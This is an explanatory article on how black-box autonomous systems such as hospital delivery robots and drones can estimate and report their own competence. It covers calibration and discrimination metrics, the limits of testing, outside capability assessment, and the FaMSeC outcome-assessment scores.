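# Competency self-assessment and human trust in black-box autonomous systems used around people

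## What does it mean for an autonomous system to be competent, and for a person to trust it?

In competency self-assessment, an autonomous system estimates how well it can do a task and reports that estimate to the people who depend on it. Engineers have worked on it for delivery vehicles, drones, robot arms and self-driving cars. Much of the software in these machines is now trained on data rather than programmed line by line, and the people who send a machine to work mostly cannot tell from its workings what it can do. A good estimate that arrives in time might let them use the machine only when it can do the job.

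For example, a robot might carry parcels through a busy hospital. An operator at a desk assigns its deliveries, watches its progress on a screen and can stop it or take over the steering. The operator did not build the robot and has never seen its code. The corridors are full of bystanders, meaning patients, visitors and nurses who neither control the robot nor see the operator's screen. A ward on the fourth floor asks for a parcel when the lobby is crowded and one lift is out of order. The operator has to decide whether to send the robot or ask a porter.

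### What drives the robot

The robot's controller, or policy, chooses its movements. It is a function that takes what the robot currently observes and returns the next action, often written a = π(s), where s is the state of the robot and its surroundings and a is the action. Engineers wrote this function as rules in older machines, but they fit a learned controller to data, either by training a neural network to imitate recorded demonstrations or by letting it try actions and rewarding good results.

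Some robots have a second component, a world model, which predicts what will happen after a given action. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, a paper on self-assessment by Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), represents it as P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), the probability of reaching the next state from the current one when the robot takes action aₜ. A robot with a world model can simulate the fourth-floor delivery many times before it sets off. Many current robots have no world model. A vision-language-action (VLA) model, as described in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025), takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs motor commands directly. Developers usually build one by adapting a network that already handles text and images so that it can control a robot.

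Inspecting a learned controller would not help the operator. A trained network is a very large collection of numbers adjusted until its outputs fitted the training data, and no single number shows that the system is unreliable near, for example, glass doors. The designers can supply only part of the missing information. Israelsen and colleagues divide the influences on a system's performance into those its designers considered and those they did not, and no designer can list every way an assumption might fail. Even the known assumptions can be so numerous that a program to check them all might need more computation than the controller itself.

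*CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) points out that a controller trained to copy demonstrated actions does not learn whether its behavior will eventually succeed, so a robot can keep moving confidently after it has missed its grasp. Many VLA policies do produce probabilities as they run, but these apply to the next small movement and do not estimate whether the whole task will succeed, which is what the operator wants to know.

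### Competence is relative

To judge whether the hospital robot is competent, we have to specify the task, the conditions and whose standard applies. Israelsen and colleagues define competence in these terms. The *agent*, which is the software with its models and data, acts in a *context*, which includes both the surroundings and the robot's own hardware. Its actions produce *outcomes*, such as delivery time or damaged goods, which an evaluator compares with a *standard*. Competence is the degree to which the agent can meet that standard. They write a measure of competence as I(· | C, A, Σ), where the dot stands for the outcomes and states being compared, C for the context, A for the agent and Σ for the standard.

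Suppose the hospital's standard is that the parcel reaches the ward within ten minutes, and the robot meets it on 95 of 100 night runs but only 70 of 100 runs during visiting hours. The robot is less competent during visiting hours, even though its software is the same. If the hospital cut the limit to five minutes, or added that nobody should have to step out of the robot's way, both figures might drop without any change in how the robot drives.

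Israelsen and colleagues make the same point with the example of an autonomous doughnut truck that must reach its customer before a motorcycle gang intercepts it. A dispatcher who knows little about the software decides whether the run goes ahead. The software should deliver bread or medical supplies about as well as doughnuts, since the cargo does not change the difficulty. But it may not cope with a late demand to save fuel or avoid every pothole if the designers never planned for it. A usable statement of competence therefore has to be precise. Their example specifies an 80 km range, a 200 kg load, a top speed of 50 km/h and roadside sensors working between 0 and 30 °C.

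The definition leaves open who sets the standard. Israelsen and colleagues list a dispatcher, a business owner, an engineer and a city official among the possible evaluators, and their candidate standards range from average delivery time to the number of police tickets and complaints. In the hospital, the operator and the management will probably choose. A patient on crutches has a strong interest in how the robot behaves at corners, but Σ won't reflect that interest unless somebody includes it. A robot can therefore be fully competent by the hospital's standard and still be a nuisance or a danger to the patient.

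A self-assessment is an estimate of competence that the system makes from its own models, internal signals or reports, and it can be wrong. Israelsen and colleagues distinguish perceived from actual competence and compare the risk to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill at a task to overrate themselves at it. One reason for such errors is that the estimate relies largely on the system's own model of the task, so a robot whose map doesn't show that a lift is broken will plan badly and still rate its plan highly.

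### Trust belongs to the person

In plain terms, trust is a person's willingness to rely on something. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that set much of the vocabulary for this field, instead defines it as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The review distinguishes trust from *reliance*, which is behavior. Beliefs about the robot shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions lead to action only if circumstances allow. The operator may trust the robot and still send a porter because setting up the delivery takes too long, while an overworked operator may send a robot they have doubts about. How people use a machine is therefore imperfect evidence of how much they trust it.

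Lee and See also explain why trust matters more as machines get harder to understand. People use trust in place of supervision when nobody can watch a machine directly, and to guide how much they rely on it when they can't practically understand it completely. The operator at the desk is in both situations.

Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the system. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, define it as the extent to which a robot's body, behavior and signals support appropriate reliance by direct users and bystanders in a given context. This is broader than Lee and See's usage, which roughly equates trustworthiness with capability. The broader definition seems better for robots in corridors, because a robot that limits contact force may still move unpredictably, and predictable movement can still end in a harmful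 collision. Pagliarani and colleagues add that a friendly shape can raise expectations before the robot has done anything.

Lee and See's older definition of trust fits bystanders awkwardly. Under it, trust arises only when a person depends on the agent for some goal. A visitor doesn't depend on the parcel's arrival, but does depend on the robot not running into them. They have to judge whether it will avoid them from how it looks and moves, because any estimate of its competence goes to the operator's screen.

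### Relying too much and too little

In 1997, the human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley gave errors in relying on automation their standard names, *misuse* and *disuse*. Misuse is overreliance, in which people depend on automation where they should not, and fail to monitor it or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. For disuse, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of their benefit.

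False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, often because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. Suppose the hospital robot fails on 50 of 1,000 deliveries, and an alarm catches 90% of the failures but also goes off on 10% of the good runs. It will sound correctly 45 times and falsely 95 times. An operator who learns that about two in three alarms are false has some reason to start ignoring them, including the correct ones.

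Parasuraman and Riley use a third term, *abuse*, for when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the person to do whatever is not automated. An example would be a hospital that gave one operator forty robots because the software could handle forty. Reports on the robots' competence would not help much if the operator had no time to read them.

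Appropriate reliance means relying on the system only when it is competent, which avoids both misuse and disuse. This goal differs from high trust. If the robot performs poorly during visiting hours, a good report lowers the operator's trust in it during those hours. Lee and See add two requirements that a single overall level of trust would miss. The first is resolution, which is low when large changes in capability produce only small changes in trust. The second is specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or mode. An operator who trusts the robot equally at midnight and at noon has poor resolution, even if that level of trust is about right for the day as a whole.

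### When a stated probability is worth something

The simplest way for the robot to help is to show on the screen a probability that the delivery will succeed. Such probabilities can be good or bad in two separate ways.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Let C be the confidence that the robot reports and let Y equal 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. Zollo and Zemel call the robot perfectly calibrated if

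$$P(Y=1 \mid C=c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

An autonomous system should complete 80% of the runs for which it reports an 80% chance of success. A robot that reports a 90% chance for each of 100 deliveries and completes 70 is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between confidence and success. Since nobody can observe the probability of a single run, researchers sort the runs by stated confidence, cut them into M groups, take the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each group, and weight each gap by the group's share of all N runs:

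$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here |B_m| is the number of runs in group m, acc(B_m) is the share that succeeded and conf(B_m) is the average confidence. A calibration error of zero is perfect, but the measurement is noisy when there are few runs. For example, a robot that is right to report 90% confidence will quite often complete all ten out of ten deliveries, or only eight.

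A robot that reports a 70% chance of success before every delivery and completes 70 of 100 has zero calibration error. But its score doesn't help anyone judge a particular delivery, because it is the same for a crowded lobby as for an empty one. It lacks *discrimination*, the degree to which a score separates the runs that will succeed from those that will fail.

The standard measure of discrimination is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of failures that an alarm catches against the share of good runs on which it goes off wrongly, as the alarm's threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it has a simpler reading. Pick one failed run and one successful run at random; the AUROC is the probability that the failed run had the higher risk score, with ties counting half:

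$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_F\,n_S}\sum_{i\in F}\sum_{j\in S}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[r_i>r_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[r_i=r_j]\Bigr)$$

F and S are the sets of failed and successful runs, n_F and n_S are their sizes, and r is the risk score, such as one minus the stated confidence. The symbol **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A result of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0.5 means it is no better than chance.

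Four imaginary robots show how a system can do well on one measure and badly on another. Each completes 70 of 100 deliveries. The third reports a 90% chance of success on 60 runs, of which 54 succeed, and 40% on the other 40, of which 16 succeed. The fourth has the same results but halves each number it displays, to 45% and 20%. The table also gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and both faults raise the score.

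| Reported confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every run | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% on every run | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 90% on 60 runs, 40% on 40 runs | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| 45% on 60 runs, 20% on 40 runs | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.29 |

Which fault matters more depends on the decision. The operator needs discrimination to pick out the deliveries that should go to a porter, and the fourth robot is adequate for this once someone notices that its numbers are too low. An operator deciding whether a 10% risk of failure is acceptable for an urgent blood sample needs calibrated numbers, so that deliveries given a 10% risk fail about 10% of the time.

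Choosing a forecast by calibration alone can favor one that gives every run the same probability of success and so cannot tell which runs will fail. This problem arises in research on real policies. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*, compared four ways of predicting success for a VLA policy that completed about nine in ten of its simulated manipulation tasks. Predicting the average success rate for every run gave the lowest calibration error, 0.017, but its AUROC was exactly 0.500, no better than chance at separating successes from failures. Their own method, which scores how closely the network's internal signals resemble those from successful demonstrations, had a higher calibration error, 0.062, but an AUROC of 0.876.

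A policy's built-in confidence can be just as uninformative. Godwin tested OpenVLA, an openly available VLA model, on 100 simulated task setups, and it completed 58. Its unmodified confidence, taken from the least certain part of each movement, had an AUROC of 0.4485 for ranking failures above successes. That is slightly below the chance level of 0.5, but with only 100 runs, the result is best read as showing that the score carried no usable information about the outcome.

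Calibration also holds only for the mix of runs on which it was measured. If the 70% robot was perfectly calibrated over a whole week but the operator then sends it out only during visiting hours, its success rate may fall while its reported confidence stays at 70%. This is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it now operates.

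### Where the idea came from

Hutchins and colleagues coined the term "machine self-confidence" in 2015, in *Representing Autonomous Systems' Self-Confidence through Competency Boundaries*. As Israelsen and colleagues describe it, the scheme displayed a set of indicators that alerted users to gaps in a system's perception and decision-making while it carried out a task. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) notes a drawback, which is that experts had to assign the self-confidence values in advance for every scenario the system might encounter. For the hospital robot, someone would have had to anticipate the broken lift and the crowded lobby and assign values to them. In later work, including that of Israelsen and colleagues, the system computes the values from its own planning.

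In January 2019, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced a program to fund work on this idea, called Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML). According to DARPA's *CAML* page, learning systems could perform well in conditions like those of their training, but could not communicate how complete that training was for a given task or how likely they were to succeed under specific conditions. The program aimed to produce systems that could communicate both. In the announcement, *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), program manager Jiangying Zhou phrased the user's question as "Under what conditions do you let the machine do its job?"

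Zhou's example is a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car reports that it distinguishes people from objects with 90% accuracy in such conditions and has done the task more than 1,000 times. The other reports 99% accuracy and fewer than 100 runs. This deliberately simple example shows why a percentage should come with the amount of experience behind it. But both percentages measure how well the cars recognize people. The rider wants to arrive without hitting anyone, and neither car gives a figure for that, so even here the assessment of competence depends on the standard chosen.

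CAML was a four-year program, with three years of research and one of demonstrations on military platforms, as Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*. SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne and BAE Systems won contracts totaling $20.9 million. The work covered how a system could record the conditions it had encountered, analyze its own task strategies, and turn both into statements that people could understand. DARPA now lists the program as complete.

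The call for proposals, which Intelligence Community News carried in *DARPA seeks proposals for CAML program*, ruled out handcrafted solutions for particular applications, which excluded anything like the hand-assigned values of 2015. Israelsen and colleagues list the kinds of measure that teams had to specify: whether the system captured all the influences on its competence (coverage), whether it captured the effect of each correctly (correctness), whether it predicted its level of competence accurately (fidelity), and whether it maintained that level (reliability). All four concern the machine, and the call stated that CAML would evaluate how accurately the machine communicated, not how people perceived its competence. That left separate experiments on people to study what an operator does with an accurate report.

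## Why are testing and observation not enough to judge a learned controller?

An operator can gather evidence about the hospital robot by watching it work or looking up its test results, without any report from the robot. Self-assessment is worth the effort only if it adds to that evidence.

### Judging by a performance

Israelsen and colleagues open their paper with a remark from a 2023 interview with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said people judge each other's abilities quickly, but their ways of "generalizing from a performance to a competence" don't apply to AI systems. A new porter who finds the fourth-floor ward through a crowded lobby can probably also cope with a broken lift, read a handwritten sign and step around a wet floor. A learned controller has whatever abilities its training produced, and its successes and failures are often nothing like a person's. A robot might cross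 the same lobby a hundred times without trouble and then stall in front of a folded wheelchair.

Watching a robot fail doesn't always put people off either. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide volunteers to a meeting room and then staged a fire. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, most of the volunteers were college students, and the robot was labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" and steered by a hidden researcher. For some volunteers, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one. While the volunteers were in the meeting room with the door closed, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they came out, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through.

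All 26 participants followed the robot, although half of them had watched it guide badly a few minutes before. That figure leaves out four people. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) reports that two never left the room and the researchers removed two others from the study. In smaller follow-up trials, an experimenter told several volunteers that the robot had broken down, and the robot later pointed others toward a dark room with no visible exit. Most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

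Some of this behavior is easy to defend. The exit at the back was real, so following the robot had little downside, and driving in circles on the way to a meeting room is weak evidence about whether a robot can point to a fire exit. Trusting the robot about the dark room is harder to defend. Some participants said they followed the robot because of its sign, and the researchers suspected that participants under time pressure had come to see it as an authority figure.

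Results from other experiments vary. Robinette (2015) found a significant loss of trust after a single failure in a navigation task. A later psychological analysis, *The Development of Overtrust*, contrasts the staged fire with earlier studies in virtual environments, where people did not follow a faulty robot, and suggests that a feeling of real danger may make people more willing to hand over responsibility. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) also set off a smoke alarm around 112 unsuspecting people, and about 95% followed the robot. But in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) describes another team's simulated evacuation in which the robot persuaded only about 12% of people. Wagner, who worked on the 2016 experiment, also warns that researchers can't assume laboratory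 results will carry over to real emergencies.

The operator at the hospital desk works in calmer conditions than someone in a smoky hallway and can watch the robot for months, so the evacuation results don't show that operators ignore bad performance. They do show that seeing a robot fail doesn't always make a person rely on it less, and that a label and a sense of urgency can outweigh what the person saw. An operator can guard against this by recording every delivery and counting the failures.

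### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the robot completes 300 test deliveries without a failure. Its true failure rate might still be above zero, because a robot that seldom fails will often get through a test by luck. If it fails with the same probability p on every run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that the record leaves plausible is the one at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

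$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3.

| Test runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

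The 95% refers to the test method. If the true failure rate were above 1%, fewer than one test in twenty would produce 300 clean runs. A hospital that makes 200 deliveries a day could therefore have two failures a day even after a test with none. One failure among the 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on how serious the failures are, which a success rate doesn't measure. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticize tests of software agents for this, because they often count a harmless formatting error and the deletion of files equally as failures. They cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, supporting that figure by testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without such an error.

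A late parcel is much less serious, and 300 runs may be enough for it. The weaker point is the assumption that p stays the same. If only 30 of the 300 test runs took place during visiting hours, the bound for visiting hours is 9.5%. If none did, the test sets no bound for those hours. A software update raises the same problem, because the 300 runs were done with the old version.

### New tasks and new conditions

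Robots that run on VLA models can succeed much less often when the task changes. *SAFE* (2025), which introduces a failure detector for these models, cites evaluations in which they completed 80–90% of tasks like those in their training but only 30–60% of unfamiliar ones without new demonstrations or retraining. More test runs on the familiar tasks, however many, would not have revealed this drop.

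Those figures are from 2025 and earlier, and newer models may have narrowed the gap. But a hospital considering such a robot could not use a factory's success rate, however high, to estimate how often the robot would succeed in the hospital's corridors.

Testing in more conditions can support some guarantees about a controller, but not all. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, a 2026 theoretical paper, shows that a finite number of tests can support a guarantee for all environments in a known family, provided they overlap enough. The number of tests required grows with how widely the environments differ, as measured by a statistical distance called the χ²-radius. The paper also shows that outside testing cannot in general certify a rule that must hold in every case, even for systems as simple as logic circuits of limited size. A controller can obey the rule "never enter an occupied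 lift" on every tested input and still break it on an untested one.

Even the favorable case can require a very large number of test runs. Suppose ten yes-or-no conditions affect the robot, such as whether the lobby is crowded, the floor is wet or a lift is out of order. They combine in 1,024 ways, and testing each combination 300 times would take 307,200 deliveries. Testers avoid this by assuming that most combinations don't matter, which is often reasonable, but with a learned controller they have little basis for choosing which ones to skip.

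### An average and today's delivery

When the operator has to decide about one delivery, the average success rate over many deliveries might be useful or useless, depending on how the failures are spread. Rabanser and colleagues note that a mean success rate does not show whether an agent fails predictably on certain tasks or equally often but at random.

Take two imaginary robots, each with 60 successes in 100 runs, ten runs on each of ten tasks. Robot A completes six of the tasks every time and the other four never. Robot B completes every task six times out of ten. Rabanser and colleagues have a measure that tells them apart. With T tasks and a success rate of p̂ₜ on task t, outcome consistency is

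$$C_{\text{out}}=1-\frac{4}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat p_t\,(1-\hat p_t)$$

This is 1 for robot A, whose success rates are all 0 or 1, and 0.04 for robot B. Robot A is much more useful because an operator who has a list of the six tasks will rarely see it fail, whereas the outcome of any job given to robot B is hard to predict. When Rabanser and colleagues applied twelve such measures to 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. The models were all software agents, so the result is not a finding about robots, but it is a reason not to assume that a rising success rate makes failures easier to foresee.

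Robot A is helpful only if someone has found out what separates the six tasks from the four. The difference may depend on conditions. For example, the robot may be able to deliver anywhere as long as no door on the route needs pushing. An operator could learn such a rule by watching the robot long enough, an outside program could work it out by experiment, or the robot could estimate its own chances of success at each job.

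### Questioning the robot from outside

Researchers at Arizona State University have developed programs that put a black-box system through chosen exercises and build a readable description of what it can do. *Asking the Right Questions* (2019), the first paper in this line of work, requires only that the system respond to simple queries, and the system need not share its user's vocabulary. Later versions handle actions whose results vary from one attempt to the next. One of these is QACE (Query-based Autonomous Capability Estimation), which Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023) describe in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*.

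QACE starts from the names of the instructions a robot accepts and a list of true-or-false statements its users understand, such as "the arm is empty". The paper's example is a café robot with an instruction to pick up an item. According to the description of this instruction, the arm must be empty, the battery must have charge, and the robot must be where the item is. If these conditions hold, the robot picks up the item with probability 0.7, loses its charge with probability 0.2 and changes nothing with probability 0.1. An operator could use this description without knowing how the software works.

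QACE has to work out how each statement relates to each instruction. A statement can appear as true, appear as false or be absent, both in an instruction's conditions and in its results. The café robot has three instructions and five kinds of statement. Even if each statement could apply to only one object at a time, there would be 30 places to fill with three options each, giving 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, possible descriptions.

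QACE fills the places one at a time. It takes two candidate descriptions that differ in a single place and uses a planning program to find an exercise on which they predict different results. To learn whether the arm must be empty, for instance, it could have the robot pick up a can and then try to pick up a plate. The robot performs the exercise several times in a simulator, and QACE discards the candidate that disagrees with what happened. If the exercise breaks down partway, QACE tries again from another starting point. When the structure is complete, it estimates the probabilities by counting. If instruction c ran N(c) times and result e followed N(c, e) times, then the estimate is

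$$\hat P(e \mid c)=\frac{N(c,e)}{N(c)}$$

Verma and colleagues tried this on five simulated systems, including the café robot, a warehouse robot and a controller for several lifts. QACE learned from a single small problem with at most seven objects, and they then checked its descriptions on larger problems. The average gap between the true and predicted probability of an outcome was close to zero for all five systems. They also compared QACE with GLIB, an earlier method that learns by having the agent pursue distant goals. QACE reached the accuracy at which one version of GLIB leveled off with at most 4% as many samples, although GLIB did slightly better on the warehouse robot, which had only two instructions.

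All five systems used planning software, so the results don't show how well QACE would describe a trained network. The method also assumes that the system can observe everything relevant and that nothing in the environment changes on its own. Neither assumption holds in a hospital corridor, where people the system can't see may come around a corner. QACE would also be harder to apply to a VLA model, which accepts any sentence as an instruction and has no fixed list of names to start from.

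The hospital or the manufacturer would have to provide a simulator that can run the robot's software, because some exercises would be unsafe on a ward. Errors in the simulator carry over into the description, so if simulated visitors always step aside, the description will be too favorable. They would also have to provide a vocabulary with a test for each term. Somebody has to decide how many people make a lobby "crowded" and write a program that checks for it. If the vocabulary has no term for a wet floor, failures on wet floors will appear as chance events with some probability, and the operator won't learn that they were avoidable.

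QACE is also subject to the limits of testing. Its probabilities are guaranteed to be correct only as the number of repetitions grows without limit, and in the experiments it repeated each exercise five times. QACE pools results across exercises, but a failure that happens once in 100 attempts still has about a 60% chance of never appearing in 50, and it would then be missing from the description. QACE's advantage over ordinary testing is that it concentrates its runs on cases where the answer is in doubt.

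In *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021) present a program that doesn't need the list of instructions. It gives an agent random tasks, translates the agent's behavior into the user's vocabulary, and treats each change it finds there as a possible capability, which it then checks with further exercises. They used simple video games in which actions always had the same result, and the agents followed hand-written rules or searched for solutions. They also tested the descriptions on people, which is less common. They recruited 108 people and analyzed the answers of 84. About half had read descriptions of what the game character could achieve, such as defeating a monster, and the others had read what each keystroke did. Those with the capability descriptions answered five questions about the character's behavior faster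 and more accurately. However, keystroke descriptions are a weak baseline, and the study didn't compare the capability descriptions with a success rate or a confidence score.

*Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to foundation models (large general-purpose networks) that plan a series of actions. It uses a tree search to design the test tasks. For software updates, *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (2022) starts from the old description and finds what has changed, which takes far fewer queries than learning everything again. This method works only for systems whose actions have fixed results.

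An outside method can also predict performance without a list of conditions. *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, from Cambridge Judge Business School, describes ADeLe, a system that scores tasks on 18 dimensions, such as how much attention they demand and how unusual they are. After a language model has attempted enough scored tasks, ADeLe builds a profile of the model's abilities and compares it with the demands of a new task to predict performance. The dimensions suit intellectual work, so a delivery robot would need others, perhaps clutter and the width of doorways.

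Outside assessment is the most direct alternative to self-assessment before a job starts, when either could give the operator a probability of success. Its advantage is independence, since an assessor with a separate simulator need not repeat an error in the robot's own map. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava add that a manufacturer can grant access to a simulator without revealing its software, which makes the check practical for a regulator or a cautious buyer.

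The two can also work together. If the outside description puts the chance of a successful pickup at 0.7 and the robot keeps reporting 0.95, someone should find out why before relying on either number. A description that QACE finished last month can use only the conditions on its list, while the robot's self-assessment can take account of today's camera images, battery reading and planned route, even if nobody thought to name them as conditions.

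## How can a robot estimate before a task whether it will succeed?

Most methods for estimating competence before a task use a world model to simulate the task many times and count how often the robot succeeds. They differ in how they turn the simulated runs into a report and in how thoroughly they check the simulation itself.

The most fully developed method is Israelsen and colleagues' Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC) framework. "Self-confidence" here means a set of computed scores, and "factorized" means that each score covers a different reason the task might go badly. The framework suits robots that plan. Such a robot has a world model, a reward function that adds points for good results and subtracts them for bad ones, and a *solver*, the program that searches for the actions likely to earn the most points.

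### Five separate scores

| Factor | Question | What would lower the score in the hospital | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | If the robot follows its plan, will the results be good enough? | Most simulated runs through the crowded lobby arrive late | Working |
| Solver quality | Is the program that finds the plan good enough for this task? | The solver has two seconds to search a building with eight lifts | Working |
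| Model quality | Does the world model match what really happens? | The lifts take twice as long as the model predicts | Partial |
| Alignment with the user's intent | Do the robot's goals match what the user wants? | The reward function counts speed, but the operator cares more about not disturbing patients | Proposals only |
| Past experience | How have this robot and others done on similar jobs? | The last three runs to this ward failed | Proposals only |

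The first two are better developed because planning and acting produce many numbers to compare, such as rewards and positions. The other three concern choices that designers made earlier, mostly by judgment. For model quality, a program can compare a log of past runs with the model's predictions, but no such log exists before the robot's first delivery in a new building. For the user's intent, Israelsen and colleagues separate *correctness* (whether the reward function ranks results as the user would) from *coverage* (whether the model includes everything that matters), and they know of no current technique for measuring coverage.

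The factors also depend on each other. Outcome assessment assumes the plan and the world model are sound, so a high score means little if either is poor. Israelsen and colleagues suggest showing the operator all available scores side by side, or using the lowest as a summary.

### From simulated runs to one number

In one example of outcome assessment, a motorcycle gang chases a doughnut delivery truck. The truck earns 1,000 points for arriving, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it, and loses 100 for every step it spends on the road. The software simulates the delivery many times. Chance affects how the truck and the gang move, so the total reward R differs from run to run.

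The user then sets R\*, the lowest acceptable total. With these rewards, a standard of zero means that the truck must arrive within ten steps without getting caught. Next, the software measures how far the runs land above and below the standard. The *upper partial moment* (UPM) is the average excess over the standard, counting runs below it as zero. The *lower partial moment* (LPM) is the average shortfall, counting runs above it as zero:

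$$\mathrm{UPM}=\int_{R^*}^{\infty}(R-R^*)\,p(R)\,dR,\qquad \mathrm{LPM}=\int_{-\infty}^{R^*}(R^*-R)\,p(R)\,dR$$

Here p(R) is the probability distribution of the total reward, which the software estimates from the simulated runs. The last step squeezes the ratio of the two moments into a score between −1 and 1. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, write it as

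$$\mathrm{OA}=\frac{2}{1+\left(\mathrm{UPM}/\mathrm{LPM}\right)^{-1}}-1=\frac{\mathrm{UPM}-\mathrm{LPM}}{\mathrm{UPM}+\mathrm{LPM}}$$

The score is 1 when no run falls short of the standard, −1 when no run exceeds it, and 0 when the average excess equals the average shortfall.

A planning robot already computes an average expected reward, but it needs another formula because many good runs can keep that average high despite a small chance of disaster. Analysts of financial portfolios use partial moments, which measure gains and losses separately, for a similar reason.

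In one set of 10,000 simulated deliveries, the gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck arrived. The truck's confidence score was below zero even though it was following the best possible plan, because the road layout and starting positions made the job hard. When Israelsen and colleagues changed the layout but kept the same software, the score rose from a total lack of confidence on a map with no escape to high confidence on one with several routes to the customer.

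### Replacing rewards with results people recognize

An operator can't be expected to know whether the right standard is 0 points or −300. Conlon and colleagues point out that reward totals make sense only to someone who knows the reward function, and that designers often adjust rewards to get the behavior they want, without trying to make each point reflect what users value. A total also combines different results, so an operator can't tell from it how much battery will be left.

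*Generalized outcome assessment* (GOA) works directly from the outcomes of simulated runs, such as a number of minutes or a battery level. Designers sort the possible outcomes into classes numbered from worst to best, and the user chooses the lowest acceptable class, z\*. Draper, one of the organizations behind the research, describes an earlier simulated mission in which a drone had to collect data from a radio tower without an adversary detecting it. The drone's assessment covered detections, data collected and battery life.

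The two moments become sums over the classes, where P(z) is the share of simulated runs that end in class z:

$$\mathrm{DUPM}=\sum_{z\ge z^*}(z-z^*+1)\,P(z),\qquad \mathrm{DLPM}=\sum_{z<z^*}(z^*-z)\,P(z)$$

$$\mathrm{GOA}=\frac{\mathrm{DUPM}-\mathrm{DLPM}}{\mathrm{DUPM}+\mathrm{DLPM}}$$

The D stands for "discrete". Without the extra 1 in the upper sum, a run that exactly met the standard would count for nothing.

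Suppose a drone has to visit at least three targets. In 25 simulated flights, it visits two targets in 5 flights, three in 10 and four in 10, which gives shares of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The upper moment is 1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.2, the lower moment is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, and the score is (1.2 − 0.2)/(1.2 + 0.2), or about 0.71. The drone visits at least three targets in 20 of the 25 flights, so its estimated chance of meeting the standard is 80%.

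The 0.71 is not a probability, and it doesn't convert into one, because it depends on how far each flight lands from the standard as well as on how many flights meet it. Two other sets of flights show this:

| Targets visited in 25 simulated flights | Flights that meet the standard | Upper moment | Lower moment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 flights visit two, 10 visit three, 10 visit four | 80% | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
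| 5 flights visit none, 20 visit three | 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| 10 flights visit two, 15 visit six | 60% | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.71 |

Israelsen and colleagues intend this, and compare the score to an engineer's safety margin. They note that a high probability of success may come from runs that barely meet the standard, which is less reassuring than meeting it by a wide margin.

However, the score is easy to misread. The framework translates scores into five labels from "very bad" to "very good". The middle label, "fair", covers scores between about −0.2 and 0.2, and Conlon and colleagues describe it as an even chance of success or failure. The second set of flights in the table would get that label, although four in five met the standard.

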